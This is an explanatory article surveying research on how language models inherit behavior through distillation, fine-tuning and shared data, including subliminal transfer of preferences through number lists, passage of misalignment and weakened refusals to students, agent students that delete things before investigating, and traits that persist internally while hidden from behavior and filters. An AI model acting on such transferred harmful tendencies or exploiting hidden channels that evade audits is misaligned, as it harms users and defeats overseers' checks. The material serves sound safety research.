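# How AI models inherit behavior through distillation, fine-tuning and company acquisitions

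## The routes by which one model's behavior can reach another

A model inherits behavior when it picks up a tendency, such as caution, flattery or a preference for certain words, from another model that developers used to build it. This can happen when a company further trains another company's finished model, when an older model writes training material for a new one, or when one model grades another's answers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses "lineage" for a chain of models in which each learns from the outputs of the one before. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cisco and the firm VAIL, instead describes ancestry as a graph, because a model can have many ancestors, which may come from different companies or countries.

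### How a language model is made

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly its internal parts affect one another. Training means adjusting those numbers.

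The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides model development into stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the answers that earn a high score more likely. The score may reflect people's preferences or an automatic check of whether a sum is right or a program runs. After release, developers often gather feedback from users and fine-tune the model again. The base model for any round of training is the model that round starts from.

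Other models can influence the one being trained at each of these stages. Web text now includes a lot of chatbot writing, so a lineage can form without anyone intending it, as Vo and colleagues point out. Developers also use models to write fine-tuning examples, which saves human labor, and to do the scoring in reinforcement learning. When users give feedback, they are responding to whichever model was in service at the time.

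### Six routes

Copying weights is the most direct route. When a developer downloads a released model and trains it further, the resulting model keeps any behavior that the new training doesn't change. Chang and colleagues sorted 46 of NVIDIA's Nemotron models by the starting point given in their release documents. Twenty-seven began from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models, nine from Meta's Llama, and ten from NVIDIA's own models.

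Training one model on another's text links their behavior more loosely. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, and in its simplest form the student sees only what the teacher wrote. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examines SWE-agent-LM-32B, a programming model that learned from recorded work sessions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student learned all the types of action the teacher used but relied on fewer of them than the teacher did.

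A teacher model can also pass on behavior through scores or probabilities for text that the student writes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model family, describes one such pipeline. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. A single new model then wrote its own answers, and training adjusted its probabilities to be closer to those of the specialists.

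The specialists had learned from reward models, which score answers, and behavior can also spread through those scores. Models learn to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including things nobody meant to reward. OpenAI's GPT-5 models, for example, picked up a habit of mentioning goblins from a reward intended for one persona.

Reused user data passes on behavior more slowly. A conversation log contains users' messages, the old model's replies and often some sign of whether users liked those replies. Suppose a companion chatbot tends to end its replies with a question, and people who get such replies stay longer. If the developer trains a successor on the longest conversations, many of the replies in that data will end with a question, and the successor will probably acquire the habit even if the two models share no weights.

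Behavior can also spread when researchers change employers, because they bring training recipes, instructions for raters and a sense of what a good reply sounds like. The new employer's models may come to resemble the old employer's even if no files are transferred, which makes this route hard to document. Google's 2024 agreement with the chatbot company Character.AI was a license-and-hire deal, in which a company licenses a startup's technology and hires its key staff without buying the startup. An outright purchase can open several routes at once, as when the sale of the coding-tool company Cursor connected the lineages of the Kimi and Grok models.

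Chang and colleagues include fewer than these six routes, using the term "model provenance" only for the descent of trained weights. Their definition covers formal distillation but not training on another model's synthetic text alone. It works for deciding what a model technically derives from, but it is too narrow for tracing behavior, because some of the best-documented traits have passed between models through teacher-written text alone.

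### What the student sees in distillation

Given the text "My favorite animal is the", a teacher model might assign a probability of 0.6 to "dog" as the next word, 0.3 to "cat" and 0.1 to "owl".

In sequence distillation, the teacher writes a continuation, most likely "dog", and the student trains on that word. It gets no direct information about the probabilities of "cat" or "owl". The student can still learn these from many samples, because sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's full probabilities, according to *On-Policy Distillation*, an explanation of these methods by the AI company Thinking Machines. The method needs only the teacher's text, so anyone who can collect a model's answers can try it.

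Logit distillation trains the student on the teacher's probability for every token. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the quantity to minimize as −Σ q(a) log p(a), where q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, p(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student therefore learns how the teacher ranks even words the teacher rarely writes. This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which text alone does not supply.

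In on-policy distillation, the student rather than the teacher writes the text, and the teacher scores each token. In a common version, the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for the token to the student's. If the student writes "owl" after giving it a probability of 0.4, and the teacher gives it 0.1, the score is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4. A negative score makes the token less likely next time, and a positive one makes it more likely. Thinking Machines compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play in positions a novice seldom reaches, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade each of the novice's own moves.

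A score of this kind gives the student little information. Song and Zheng observe that it can mark a word as a poor choice without pointing to a better one. But it can still pass on an attitude. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used teachers with opposite attitudes to harm to score students' own answers to ordinary knowledge questions, and the students' attitudes diverged in the same direction as their teachers'. The kinds of distillation can also be combined, because where the text comes from and how much of the teacher's probabilities the student receives are separate choices. For example, a developer can give the student the teacher's full probabilities at every point of a text that the student wrote.

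### Dispositions, skills and styles

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) use the definition from psychology, in which dispositions are the underlying tendencies that shape responses in social contexts. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) use the near-synonym "propensity" for what a system tends to do, and distinguish it from capability, which is what the system can do.

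A model's abilities and tendencies can change separately. Tang and Yen made two versions of one Qwen model, which scored 74.0% and 74.5% on a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. In scenarios that set an operational goal against a risk of hurting someone, one version avoided the harm 24.9% of the time and the other 56.3%. Some tendencies do lower test scores, however. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that between systems of similar ability, differences in propensity lead to predictable differences in task performance. For instance, a model that tends to answer without the necessary information does worse on a test where half the questions have no answer in the passage.

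Style is easier to copy than accuracy or disposition. Thinking Machines warn that a student can pick up a teacher's manner and confidence without its accuracy. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) separated style from disposition in an experiment reported in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They fine-tuned a teacher on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response, then had it write plans for harmless chores such as listing directories. They discarded every plan that mentioned a deletion and trained a student on the rest. The teacher's plans had shrunk to around 9 to 14 words, from about 65 in the original model. Harmless comparison teachers wrote equally short plans. When the agents could investigate before acting, the students of those comparison teachers destroyed something before investigating hardly more often than the unmodified model did, while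 the student of the deletion-trained teacher did so far more often.

A single startling reply is weak evidence of a disposition, since a model picks its words partly by chance. For this reason, Taubenfeld and colleagues sampled twenty replies to each of more than two thousand scenarios. Asking a model about itself is also unreliable, as the models in their study often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive course. Even consistent replies are not conclusive, because different underlying tendencies can produce the same behavior under the conditions tested. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes disrupting a model's usual behavior, then removing the disruption and observing whether the behavior returns.

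Some researchers doubt that language models have much of a personality to measure. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), which covers dozens of models, makes this case. This is a serious objection to giving a chatbot a personality score. It is less of a problem for studies of inheritance, which can compare two student models on the same scenarios and test only whether one reliably acts differently.

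### Resemblance without inheritance

Two models may behave alike because their pretraining data overlaps. Pretraining data has a large effect on a system's propensities, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and developers draw much of it from the same internet. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one reply from each of ten models from different families on everyday dilemmas. Even where people split about evenly, agreement among the models never dropped below 83%. Such agreement doesn't mean that the models descended from one another. Some of it may be inherited through chatbot text on the web or shared teacher models, but how much can't be determined from this figure.

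Two companies may also choose the same design. If both tell their raters to prefer warm replies that end in a question, both chatbots will be warm and inquisitive, even if no model, data or employee passes between the companies. Chang and colleagues list shared training objectives, architectures and data among the innocent causes of similarity. The distinction between independent design and inheritance is less clear when one company reads a rival's published guidelines and writes similar ones. It has then taken an idea from the rival, as it might by hiring one of the rival's employees, but no part of the rival's model.

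A prompt can also produce the behavior at run time. Most chatbots work under a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's message. *EigenBench* (2025) combined each of five models with each of five prompted personas, including a utilitarian and a Taoist, and had the models judge one another's conduct. The persona explained 79% of the variation in the scores and the underlying model 21%. Removing the prompt is an obvious way to check where a behavior comes from, but even if the behavior disappears, training may have contributed to it. Vo and colleagues trained student models that kept mentioning owls under the default system prompt and stopped completely without it, although measurements inside the models still showed a trace of the training. Testing under several prompts is therefore safer.

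### The neutral-origin test

A behavior is inherited if it would be absent or weaker had a neutral origin replaced the suspected one and everything else stayed the same. The effect of the origin is how much more often the finished model shows the behavior with the suspected origin than with the neutral one. Shared web text, a common design and a run-time prompt can also make models behave alike, but they are the same in both cases and so don't contribute to the difference.

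Comparing a model before and after training does not answer this question. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer measures how often a student flatters the user:

| | Suspected teacher | Neutral teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% |
| After training | 30% | 27% |

In the left-hand column, flattery triples, rising by 20 points. The right-hand column shows that 17 of those points appear with any teacher, perhaps because the training examples were all polite, so the suspected teacher accounts for three. Someone who saw only the left-hand column would attribute all 20 to that teacher.

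The deletion experiment had a milder form of this problem. On ambiguous tasks, where deleting was possible but nobody had asked for it, the biased teacher's student made a destructive action its first real move 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the untouched model. Dang and colleagues then trained students from two harmless teachers. The rate was 16.4% for the student whose teacher had practiced on random tasks, and 6.9% for the one whose teacher had practiced on the same 150 tasks with every destructive tool swapped for a reversible one. Training on short plans seems to teach a model to act immediately, and sometimes the action is destructive. When the agents could look around before acting, both harmless students fell to within two percentage points of the untouched model, while the biased teacher's student stayed 20 points above the student of the reversible-tool teacher. That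 20-point gap is the better estimate of what the biased teacher passed on, but it averages training runs that varied widely. In the single-step version, the biased teacher's student had rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% across three runs.

The error can also hide an inheritance. In Tang and Yen's study, one of the students, IBM's Granite, avoided harm in 24.1% of scenarios before training and in 28.1% after learning from the harm-accepting teacher. Comparing only those two scores makes the teacher look harmless or even mildly beneficial. But the same student reached 44.7% when it learned from the unmodified version of the teacher, so the harm-accepting version left its score more than 16 points lower.

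Keeping everything else the same is difficult. The filter in the deletion experiment removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans and almost none of the harmless teachers', so the students differed in how much training data they received as well as in which teacher wrote it. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, so each student got the same set of questions. The test can also miss a teacher's influence when the teacher and the web text would each have been enough to produce a habit, because replacing the teacher then changes nothing.

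Outside the laboratory, the second training run seldom exists, since no company retrains a large model with a neutral teacher or different staff just so that outsiders can compare the results. Outsiders have to use the nearest substitute, such as a sister model that the same company built without the suspected origin, or a version from before a particular reward was introduced. These substitutes usually differ in several respects at once, so they support a weaker claim. Choosing a good one requires knowing what went into each model, and the model bill of materials that Chang and colleagues suggest buyers could require could provide that information.

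## Number sequences that pass on a preference, over one generation and over ten

In a laboratory, researchers can train a second student for comparison, one whose teacher lacks the suspected trait, which companies almost never do. In the best-known experiments of this kind, described in *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy favored owls too. They use the term "subliminal learning" for the passing of a trait through teacher-written data that has no visible connection with it. *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

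### The owl experiment

The teacher in the main experiment was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a system prompt telling it to love owls. Cloud and colleagues asked it to continue short lists of numbers. A typical request gives five numbers, such as 192 and 437, and asks for up to ten more with at most three digits each. A filter discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format. It removed between 23% and 38% of the replies, according to Vo and colleagues. Cloud's team kept 10,000 of the rest for each student so that all had the same amount of data.

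The student was the original model without the owl prompt. The researchers fine-tuned it on the lists, then asked for its favorite animal in fifty different wordings. They also trained a control student on numbers that the original model had written with no system prompt. The unprompted model is thus the neutral starting point that the test for inheritance requires.

According to *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release on the study, students mentioned the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favorite. The teacher's preference therefore accounts for roughly 48 percentage points.

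To check whether the filter had missed any disguised references to owls, Cloud and colleagues read many of the lists, asked language models to classify them, and put lists into a model's prompt to see whether that was enough to reveal the trait. None of these methods reliably detected it.

### Harmful teachers, code and reasoning

The same procedure passed on misalignment, a tendency toward harmful behavior that developers did not intend. A misaligned teacher wrote number lists, and the researchers removed any numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student trained on the filtered lists still produced harmful outputs.

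The effect does not depend on numbers either, since students also acquired a teacher's preference for an animal from code the teacher had written. In another experiment, teachers wrote reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model produces before it answers a math problem. One teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues kept only traces that led to correct answers and contained nothing misaligned. The misaligned teacher's student still became misaligned, while the students of aligned teachers did not. This experiment is the closest of these to commercial practice, because developers often train models on filtered reasoning from other models.

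The researchers acknowledge that a favorite animal is a very simple trait. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports transferring more complicated ones, including better letter counting, a backdoor and a tendency to hack when working as an agent, but the results depended on the exact setup.

It's also not clear that what students inherit is always a preference. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from a teacher that loved cats and others on numbers from a teacher that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, the first group named a cat in 42% of answers and the second in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. These students had picked up the topic of cats but very little of the teacher's attitude. The result was different for the color crimson, which students named as their favorite 65% of the time if their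 teacher loved it and 3% of the time if their teacher hated it. Most experiments use only teachers that like something, so they can't distinguish a student's liking for it from a tendency to mention it.

### The shared-start theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why unrelated data can have this effect. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights a short distance. If the student then takes one small enough step toward imitating the teacher's outputs, on any input, that step cannot take it further from the teacher, as measured by the loss the teacher was trained on.

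In symbols, let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights. For some input, such as a request for numbers, let J be the table of how fast each output changes as each weight changes, which mathematicians call the Jacobian. The teacher's outputs on that input differ from the student's by about JΔ. To shrink the squared difference, gradient descent changes the student's weights by δ = ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive step size. It follows that

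Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The left side measures how far the student's step goes in the teacher's direction. The right side is a positive number times a square, so it can't be negative. Since Δ is the direction that lowered the teacher's training loss, moving along it tends to lower that loss for the student too.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Suppose training the teacher to prefer owls raised its first weight by 3 and its second by 1, and the numbers the model writes depend on the first weight minus the second. The teacher's number output has gone up by 2. To match it, the student raises its first weight by 1 and lowers its second by 1. The second weight has moved away from the teacher's value, but the overall movement is still toward the teacher because 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2, which is positive. The student's training data contains nothing about owls, but the student still moves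 toward the teacher that prefers them because the weights that affect numbers also affect the preference for owls.

This argument requires both models to have the same J, and they do because they start from the same weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) makes this point in its version of the proof.

The theorem covers much less than the experiments do. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as local, meaning it guarantees the direction of the student's first step but not of later ones. It doesn't give the size of the effect, which is zero if the teacher's change makes no difference to its outputs on the chosen input. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the teacher in the main owl experiment had the original weights and a special prompt. Real students also train for hundreds of steps, on text that the researchers have sampled and filtered.

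*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines what happens after the first training step in a much smaller network. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits using ten outputs, one for each digit, and had three spare outputs that this training did not use. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only to match the three spare outputs on images of random noise. Although it saw no digits in training, it classified them with 55% accuracy on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

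At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that would best imitate the spare outputs with the direction that would best improve digit recognition. The two agreed slightly on 78% of steps, but the average agreement was only 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions. When they repeated the training but removed the shared part of each step whenever the two directions agreed, the student imitated the spare outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. In this network, a slight bias in the right direction, repeated over many steps, produced the whole effect. This may not hold for language models, which are far larger and learn from sampled words.

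### Numbers from a different model

Cloud and colleagues found that the number lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. This suggests that the lists don't contain a hidden message about owls, since any capable model might learn such a message. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and the researchers think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier checkpoint.

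The theorem suggests a reason. In a model with different starting weights, the weights that affect numbers have no particular connection with the weights that affected owls in the teacher. Imitating the teacher's numbers could therefore strengthen the student's preference for owls, weaken it or leave it unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point by treating the teacher as practically a random network, which scrambles a preference into numbers in a way that only a network with the same structure can reverse.

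*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that a student is much more likely to pick up a teacher's preference if the two share a starting point, but that this is not strictly necessary. The paper used versions of Pythia, a small open model, that differ in known ways. A run counted as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. When the teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of runs succeeded, with a median gain among the successes of 35.3 percentage points. When they had the same starting weights but were pretrained on the data in a different order, 47% succeeded, with a median gain of 6 points. When both the starting weights and the order differed, 19% succeeded, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A few of those runs still had large effects, up to 61 points, but the strongest transfer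 between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

The advantage of a shared starting point largely disappeared when the student wrote the text and received the teacher's full probabilities, including the probability of the favored animal's name. Traits can also pass between model families through ordinary prose, which can reflect a teacher's traits in more ways than numbers can.

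### Divergence tokens and steering vectors

The theorem does not identify which numbers in a list carry the trait or what changes inside the student. An early proposal was that some words and numbers are linked within a model, so making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. But later experiments found that students can acquire the trait even when the data contains no such linked numbers.

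The researchers who ran those experiments proposed instead that the preference passes through divergence tokens, the places in a text where two teachers with different dispositions would predict different next tokens. A teacher that loves owls and one that loves cats would continue most lists the same way, but occasionally one would write 574 where the other would write 384. The main evidence, as Amjith and colleagues describe it, is that transfer mostly disappears when training skips these places. The idea could also explain why a greater variety of lists helps. A single divergence token might fit a love of owls, eagles or wolves, but only the teacher's actual trait fits all the divergence tokens.

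Tang and colleagues found a result that this account doesn't obviously predict. They recorded only how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing each number independently with those frequencies. These artificial lists kept between 40% and 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, and 5% to 36% in OLMo, another open model family. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling numbers among a teacher's replies sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. Models seem to differ in whether the trait lies mostly in which numbers they choose or mostly in the order.

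Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, compared changes in the teacher's and student's activations, the intermediate values a model's layers produce as it processes text. Adding a fixed list of values, called a steering vector, to the activations can push a model's behavior in a particular direction. The researchers measured the average change in the teacher's activations when its system prompt told it to love an animal, compared with a neutral prompt. They measured the student's change during training in the same way. The two changes came to point in similar directions, whereas a student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers showed little alignment.

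They also tested whether the vector causes the transfer. Removing it from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect on students, even though the system prompt was still there. Resetting the student's activations along its own vector to the original model's values removed more than half of the trait. The vectors also helped predict which traits would pass. Among 16 animals, students generally learned to prefer those whose vector could make the original Qwen model name the animal. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never did so, and no student learned to prefer any of these four animals.

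This account is compatible with divergence tokens, which concern where the signal is in the data rather than what the student does with it. Unlike the theorem, it also covers a teacher whose preference comes only from a prompt. It offers another reason for failures of transfer between models. Adding OLMo's own vector for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen teacher with that trait had written. But the vector isn't the whole explanation, since Blank and colleagues acknowledge that adding the student's vector to the original Qwen model doesn't reproduce all of the student's liking for cats.

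### Whether the effect depends on low-rank fine-tuning

Most of the experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. LoRA leaves an original table of weights W unchanged and adds a correction, giving W + (α/r)BA. B and A are two much thinner tables, r is the rank, which limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and α sets the correction's overall size. Full fine-tuning can change every weight independently.

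Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students on 10,000 lists of numbers. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks (8 for a preference for cats and 64 for eagles), weak at very low and very high ranks, and absent under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning. If this were true in general, subliminal learning would matter much less for companies that train all of a model's weights.

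Other experiments contradict the strong version of this claim. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at every rank, although low ranks need a higher one. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found the most transfer at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 lists, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference for cats. Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia.

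The extra lists have to be new. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 10,000 lists forty times, and at higher ranks this produced less transfer than two passes through 25,800 lists. They think a very flexible student can memorize a small set of lists, whereas a constrained student, or one with too many lists to memorize, has to find a simple change that accounts for all of them, such as becoming more like a cat-loving model. Penalties that discouraged large changes to the weights also increased transfer in high-rank students, which supports this explanation.

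In each case, Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that gave the most transfer while the student still wrote coherently. Their figures therefore show how much transfer is possible and may overstate how much a typical training run would produce. Still, they establish that transfer requires neither low-rank training nor a small dataset. They also mean that nobody can judge a dataset's risk from the data alone, because the same lists may have almost no effect in one training run and a strong effect in another.

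### How much of a trait passes

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a teacher's behavior transfers to a student. The researchers weakened a teacher's safety training by controlled amounts, using a steering vector that suppresses refusals of harmful requests. The steered teacher answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a student with the same base model trained on the answers. A control student trained on the unsteered teacher's answers to the same prompts. The researchers then gave each model 100 harmful requests and counted its unsafe responses.

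Their transfer ratio is the student's increase in unsafe responses over the control student, divided by the teacher's increase over the unsteered teacher. A ratio of 0 means no increase transferred, and 1 means the student's increase matched the teacher's. The percentages below are rates of unsafe responses.

| Steering strength | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Qwen2.5 ratio | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Llama-2 ratio |
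|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 4% | 6% | – | 1% | 2% | – |
| −0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| −0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| −0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |

For the most heavily steered Qwen teacher, the calculation is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or 0.61. Qwen students grew steadily less safe as their teachers did. Llama students barely changed until the teacher was complying with nearly everything. Konig and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training is more resistant, since Qwen students were already changing at steering strengths that barely affected Llama students. However, the same steering strength doesn't necessarily affect both models equally, because the steering vectors are specific to each model and differ in length.

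These ratios may overstate how much passes through hidden signals. The teachers wrote ordinary prose, and the researchers removed broken answers but, as Vo and colleagues point out, did not filter for the trait, so some answers may have had a visibly more compliant tone. The experiment also had no teacher steered in a random direction, so it can't rule out that disturbing a teacher in any way makes its students less safe. The figures are also imprecise because each model was tested on 100 prompts. For the student at 60%, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 69%.

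### Ten generations of owls

Konig and colleagues asked whether such effects would build up over repeated rounds of distillation. Vo and colleagues tested this with the owl preference and found that it faded but was still there after ten rounds.

The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 questions and answers, all of whose answers named the owl. This teacher, generation zero, wrote 30,000 continuations of number lists, and a filter kept only those containing nothing but digits and punctuation. A fresh copy of the original Qwen model trained on the remaining lists and became generation one. Generation one then wrote numbers for generation two, and so on to generation ten. Because every generation started as a fresh copy, only the numbers could carry the preference forward. The researchers ran three such lineages, each with its own teacher.

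They tested every generation on twenty new prompts that involved choosing an animal, such as which species a podcast should cover, and collected three answers to each. The original model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers, while the three teachers mentioned one in every answer. Across the three lineages, owls appeared in 55.6% of answers in generation one and 21.1% in generation ten.

The first step cost far more than any later one, but it was also a different kind of step. The teachers had learned from text about owls, and all the later generations learned from numbers. Nine steps separate generation one from generation ten, so the average proportion that survived each of them is

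(0.211 / 0.556)^(1/9) ≈ 0.898.

Each later step lost an average of about 10% of the remaining owl mentions, a rate that would halve them every six or seven generations. The decline slowed from about 14% per step up to generation five to about 7% per step after that. Ten generations are too few to show whether the preference would eventually disappear or level off.

These figures describe three favorable cases. Vo and colleagues picked only one of the three random seeds in advance. They chose the other two, seeds 2 and 7, because those teachers' number lists mostly passed the filter. All eight teachers they trained mentioned owls in every test answer, but the share of their lists that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The teacher with the lowest share mostly wrote words when asked for numbers, which left only 444 usable lists, and its student barely picked up the preference.

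To test whether the shortage of data alone could explain this, the researchers trained students on just 444 lists from one of the successful teachers. These students mentioned owls 3.9% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a student trained on all of that teacher's lists and given the same questions. So a strict filter can limit subliminal learning by leaving less data, even though it can't identify which lists carry the trait. A developer who generated more lists to make up the shortfall might lose that protection.

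### A trait that is present but not expressed

What a model says is an incomplete guide to what it has learned. Vo and colleagues therefore also measured each generation's activations with a probe. They recorded how the activations of the owl-loving teachers differed from those of the original model, and averaged these differences to get a direction. A student's score is how far its own activations have moved from the original model's along that direction:

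score = v · (h_student − h_original),

where h is a model's activations at the end of a prompt and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. For each lineage, they built v from the teachers of the other two, so that a student's score didn't depend on quirks of its own teacher.

The probe score fell more slowly than owl mentions did. By generation ten, owl mentions had fallen to 21.1% of the teachers' rate, and the probe score in one of the later layers had fallen to 57.5% of the teachers' score.

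The gap became much wider when the researchers removed Qwen's default system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. Without it, the generation-ten students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their probe scores remained positive on all twenty prompts, at about 30% of the usual level. The original teachers still mentioned owls in 75% to 87% of their answers without the system prompt, so the test could detect the preference.

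The students had trained with the default prompt in place, and their new behavior seems to have become tied to it. Nief and colleagues found the same dependence in students of a wolf-loving teacher. At one LoRA rank, a student trained with the default prompt mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with it and 12.9% without it, close to the original model's 8.9%. The researchers also switched the LoRA correction on and off at individual words. For cats and eagles, applying it only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt restored most of the preference.

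Vo and colleagues then tested whether the change inside the students could still affect behavior, even though the students never mentioned owls without a system prompt. They took the average difference in activations between a generation-ten student and the original model, and added it to the original model as a steering vector. With no system prompt, the steered model mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers. The same procedure with students from a lineage that had never had the preference produced no mentions of owls.

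The method used to sample a model's words can also hide a trait. In the blog post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, Feng tracked a student model as it learned to prefer cats. For the first thousand training steps, it almost never named the cat as its favorite animal, but the probability it gave to the word "cat" rose throughout. The usual sampling method ignores very unlikely words, so the preference didn't affect the student's answers until that probability passed a threshold.

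Probes also have weaknesses. When Vo and colleagues built a decoy direction from two sets of prompts about dolphins, the owl students scored positively on it too, so a positive score alone isn't enough to identify a model's trait. The researchers also needed the teachers to build the main probe, and an outside auditor may not have them. The steering test needs only the student and its base model, but the researchers knew to look for owls in the results.

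## Ordinary exam answers that carry a teacher's attitude to harm

Many developers train a model on another model's correct answers to exam questions, often with the two models coming from different companies, while few train one on lists of random numbers. Tang and Yen tested whether a teacher's attitude to harming people passes to its students under these more realistic conditions, and found that it often does. They use the term "imprinting" for a shift in a student's behavior that depends on which teacher wrote or scored its ordinary task data.

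### Two teachers with opposite attitudes

Both teachers began as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Tang and Yen trained them on the same 22 short scenarios, each stopping at a decision with two possible endings. In one scenario, a change carries a two percent chance of injury. The cautious ending is to hold the change until the risk is gone, and the harm-accepting ending is to proceed because two percent is low enough. One teacher learned to favor the cautious endings and the other the harm-accepting ones. During training, the researchers also pushed each model's activations toward the opposite ending, so the model had to learn a preference strong enough to overcome the push.

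The main test was ManagerBench, a benchmark in which a model manages an operation and chooses between two options. In most scenarios, one option serves the operation's goal but carries a stated risk to people. Harm avoidance is the share of these scenarios in which the model chooses the other option. In the control scenarios, only property is at risk, and the pragmatic choice is to pursue the goal. These controls help distinguish a model that protects people from one that avoids every kind of loss.

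The original Qwen3 avoided harm in 50.6% of scenarios. Training lowered that to 24.9% for the harm-accepting teacher and raised it to 56.3% for the harm-avoiding teacher, a much smaller change. Neither teacher became noticeably more willing to answer harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, the original model complied with 4.5%, the harm-accepting teacher with 5.5% and the harm-avoiding teacher with 5.0%.

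Tang and Yen also made a control teacher, using 22 pairs of endings about choices such as whether to give a distance in metres or feet. It avoided harm in 48.6% of scenarios, close to the original's rate. The control was necessary because, in an earlier pilot where models learned to agree or disagree with short statements, training on harmless statements produced 59% to 68% of the increase in harm acceptance that the intended statements did. The researchers dropped that format after the pilot.

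### The students

The teachers answered science questions with step-by-step reasoning. Tang and Yen kept only the 6,943 questions that all four versions of Qwen3 answered correctly. They used the control teacher's answers to help select the questions, but trained no student on them. The original Qwen3 was the students' neutral teacher.

The table gives each student's harm avoidance. The last column is the gap between the students of the two opposed teachers, calculated before rounding.

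| Student | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% | 15.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 23.5 |

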